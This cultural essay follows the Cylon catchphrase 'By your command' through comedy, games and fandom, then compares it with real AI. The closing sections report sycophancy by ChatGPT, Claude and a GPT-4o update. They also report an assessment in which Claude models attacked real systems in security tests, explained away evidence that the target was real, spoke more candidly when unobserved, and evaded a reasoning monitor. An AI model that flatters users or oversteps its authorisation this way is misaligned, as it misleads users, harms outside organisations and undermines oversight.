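Writers and fans outside the franchise have mostly used "By your command" to express obedience, leaving out the Cylons' revolt. In "The Thief of Baghead", a 2012 episode of the animated comedy *Futurama*, LeRoy, the butler to an actor named Langdon Cobb, answers him with the phrase. Battlestar Wiki's *Futurama* page lists the line among dozens of references to the 1978 series. The joke is that the reply is slightly too grand for a butler, who would normally say "Very good, sir". An earlier episode, "Bendin' in the Wind", put a Centurion on stage with Art Garfunkel, as "Cylon and Garfunkel", at a charity concert for broken robots.

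Video games use the phrase more seriously. In the strategy game *StarCraft* (1998), some soldiers of the Protoss, an alien race, say "By your command" to acknowledge the player's orders. A pilot of the Vasudans, an alien people in the *FreeSpace* space-combat games, says it too. This is very close to how the Centurions use the phrase, but the player has no reason to find it sinister because these soldiers are on the player's side. *StarCraft* came out five years before the miniseries, so its writers must have taken the line from the original series.

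Battlestar Wiki describes a comic podcast sketch in which Cylons stage a revolt of sorts over the kind of grievances office workers have. Baltar orders two Centurions, Cylon Jim and Cylon Phil, to capture Captain Apollo. Jim says "By your command", but Phil refuses because he is auditioning for a part in *Oklahoma!*. Three episodes later, Baltar tells them to destroy *Galactica*, and they have more complaints for the Imperious Leader.

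Among fans the phrase is mainly nostalgic. Dale Long, who goes by GoldCylon, founded the costuming group By Your Command in 2005, while the remake was on the air, but the group is devoted to the older Cylons. Its volunteer members build costumes and props from the 1978 series and *Galactica 1980* and share what they learn on a forum. They also welcome builds from *Star Wars*, *RoboCop* and *Doctor Who*. Anyone who recognises the group's name probably remembers the older Cylons' chrome armour.

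The toy collector Brian Heiler used the phrase as the title of a post on his blog, Plaid Stallions, which had comments by May 2010. One reader fondly remembered going on "that tour", and another asked whether the Cylon had a beer belly. In *Hello Gaius my old freind* (2012), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, several people complained about how the remake had turned out. A user called Ironmouth had hoped to hear the sound of the red eye from the first series. Greg_Ace answered, "By your command." The reply is both nostalgic and a small joke about obedience, because Greg_Ace is playing a Centurion who has just received a request.

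These examples contain little or no menace. They also don't depend on who built the Cylons, so the confusion between the two origin stories doesn't affect them.

### Real machines

People who compare a real machine to a Cylon usually mean its voice or looks. According to Battlestar Wiki, fans gave the name to the computerised announcements at an airport terminal that opened in 1980, which were used until a refurbishment in 1996. Programmers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used "cylon" in their code for a status bar that moved back and forth like a Centurion's eye. In *Look how much Boston Dynamics' bipedal robots have improved in 10 years*, a Boing Boing forum thread, one reply consists of the word "Cylon", and someone else begs the poster not to give the designers any more ideas.

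"By your command" is not a widespread AI meme, and nothing suggests that it ever came close to becoming one. Well-documented cases of anyone applying the phrase itself to a voice assistant, chatbot, AI agent or working robot are very hard to find, though somebody has surely made a smart speaker say it at home.

Real assistants have borrowed from science fiction other than *Battlestar Galactica*. In January 2017, Kittie reported in *Mass Effect Easter Egg Found On the Amazon Echo* that Amazon's assistant Alexa answered the question "Does this unit have a soul?" with "Keelah se'lai", a common phrase among the quarians, a people in the *Mass Effect* games. Kotaku Australia's *One Of Mass Effect’s Best Moments Is An Amazon Echo Easter Egg* traces the exchange to the end of the conflict between the quarians and the geth, a race of machines the quarians had built. Amazon had therefore put a joke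 about a robot uprising into a household product.

Hobbyists prefer HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi HAL 9000 Voice Assistant Uses Pi Zero 2 W* describes a working assistant that Jürgen Pabel built into a 3D-printed copy of HAL's panel, with a small round screen for the red eye. In *HAL 9000*, Gregory describes another by Jan Aranda Arcas and wonders why more people don't use HAL as their model. HAL works better than the Centurions as a joke about helpful machines because his most famous line is a polite refusal that is funny without explanation, while "By your command" sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know who says it.

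*Why so quick to concede, Claude?*, a UW-Green Bay essay about subservient chatbots, doesn't mention the Cylons. Its writer, who was three when *Star Wars* came out, thinks of that film's droids instead. In an informal test, he told ChatGPT that the Earth is flat. ChatGPT disagreed and listed evidence, but under pressure it agreed to argue the flat-earth case with disclaimers, and after a further demand it dropped the disclaimers. Microsoft's Copilot, given the same prompts, kept to the facts. The writer, a former bartender, compares ChatGPT to his first bar job, where the staff wore shirts that read "The Customer is King" and the customers behaved accordingly.

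Users of real AI also complain about a deferential stock phrase. In 2025, pr337h4m posted a complaint about Anthropic's assistant, *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything*, on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where it received 773 points. One commenter pointed out that Claude's official account on X had used the same words as its first post, so the company evidently knew about the habit.

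A Centurion that says "By your command" accepts an order without commenting on whether it is a good one, whereas Claude defers to users by telling them their opinion is correct when it says "You're absolutely right!" Claude's reply is worse when the opinion is wrong, because the user may have been asking whether it was right.

### What people quote when they compare Cylons with AI

Battlestar Wiki calls "By your command" arguably the most popular phrase of the saga, but the actors and critics who connect the Cylons with present-day AI tend to quote something else.

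At Rose City Comic Con in 2025, Edward James Olmos urged people to watch the remake again because it had "become a reality with Elon [Musk] making 1 billion toasters right as we speak". The billion was an exaggeration. McMillan, in *Battlestar Galactica's Cylons are being created now by Elon Musk*, explains that "toaster" was the show's rude word for a Cylon and compares it to "clanker", a more recent insult for robots. Olmos went on to predict robots that would clean windows, look after children and pick food in the fields, and he said Moore had told him it was sad that his reality had come true. This is close to the remake's backstory, and the Cylon reply would have suited it well, but Olmos used the humans' insult for the machines instead.

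Tricia Helfer talked about the show and AI, without quoting any of its lines, when Fox News Digital interviewed her at the Beverly Hills Film Festival. "We did warn against AI while we were shooting it," she said in the interview, which WZDM republished. She had recently watched the series again and found it more relevant than before. She worried about a "slippery slope" from using AI to having it "control us a little bit", and she wanted regulation. The interview dates from 2025 at the earliest, because it mentions that the streaming service Peacock had halted its planned new version, which happened in the summer of 2024. Sam Esmail, the producer of that version, was more sceptical in 2023, when he called the idea of robots becoming our overlords "very facile and overly simplistic".

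*I, for one, welcome our android overlords* (2009), a column about two conferences on the future of AI, carries the tag "cylons" and opens with a toaster that might try to kill its owner. Its title adapts a stock phrase from *The Simpsons*, where a newsreader hastily offers his services to invading insects. In the column's version a human defers to machines, the reverse of the Cylon reply.

Salon's *“Battlestar Galactica” had Cylons — We have AI*, published in May 2026 when the remake had just arrived on Paramount+, makes two comparisons. Cylons passed unnoticed among humans, and AI has made it hard to tell what is real on a screen. The Colonies fell because the Cylons hacked their networked systems, and *Galactica* survived because Adama had refused to connect his ship. The essay recommends relying on people more than on circuitry, and it also ends with the humans' line, "So say we all".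 *Edward James Olmos Turned ‘So Say We All’ Into a Battle Cry* (Gross, 2026) likewise treats that line as the emotional centre of the remake.

One reason is probably that these people are all talking about the remake, which uses the phrase only a few times. Its Centurions are mostly silent, and its most memorable Cylons are dangerous because they look human. A robot soldier's reply to an order is of little use to someone describing worries about fake videos or networked power stations.

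Serious Insights' *Countdown to Comic-Con* compares Cylons with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It argues that these systems have no intentions and will harm people only if a human wants them to or is careless about the morality of an instruction. On this view, which is closer to the Centurions of 1978, the danger is an obedient machine with a bad or negligent commander.

### Two real systems

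If "By your command" were shorthand for a deferential manner that hides a danger, it would partly fit an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

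The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

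The pleasant manner also helped the update pass its review. Early users liked it and the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

When Specter flatters Baltar in "The Young Lords", he is covering up the loss of a prisoner. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's agreeableness, by contrast, does not suggest a hidden purpose behind it, and the harm came entirely from the agreement itself.

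In the second case, the machines did too much. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

Anthropic found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and explained away signs that their surroundings were real. It found no aims beyond the task and no attempt to hide evidence, which rules out the remake's kind of revolt. The 1978 pattern doesn't fit either, because the Centurions' commanders wanted the Colonies burned, whereas nobody at Anthropic wanted a real company attacked. Serious Insights could fairly point to human negligence in the setup, but negligence doesn't explain why a model would carry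 on after seeing good evidence of the mistake.

The models also behaved differently from one another, which a stock reply would hide. One model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, although it usually kept going when Anthropic reran the episode. Another was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying because it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and stronger hints that this was false barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

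The Mythos 5 incident comes closest to a reassuring reply that conceals a danger. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Tests of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic also tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.
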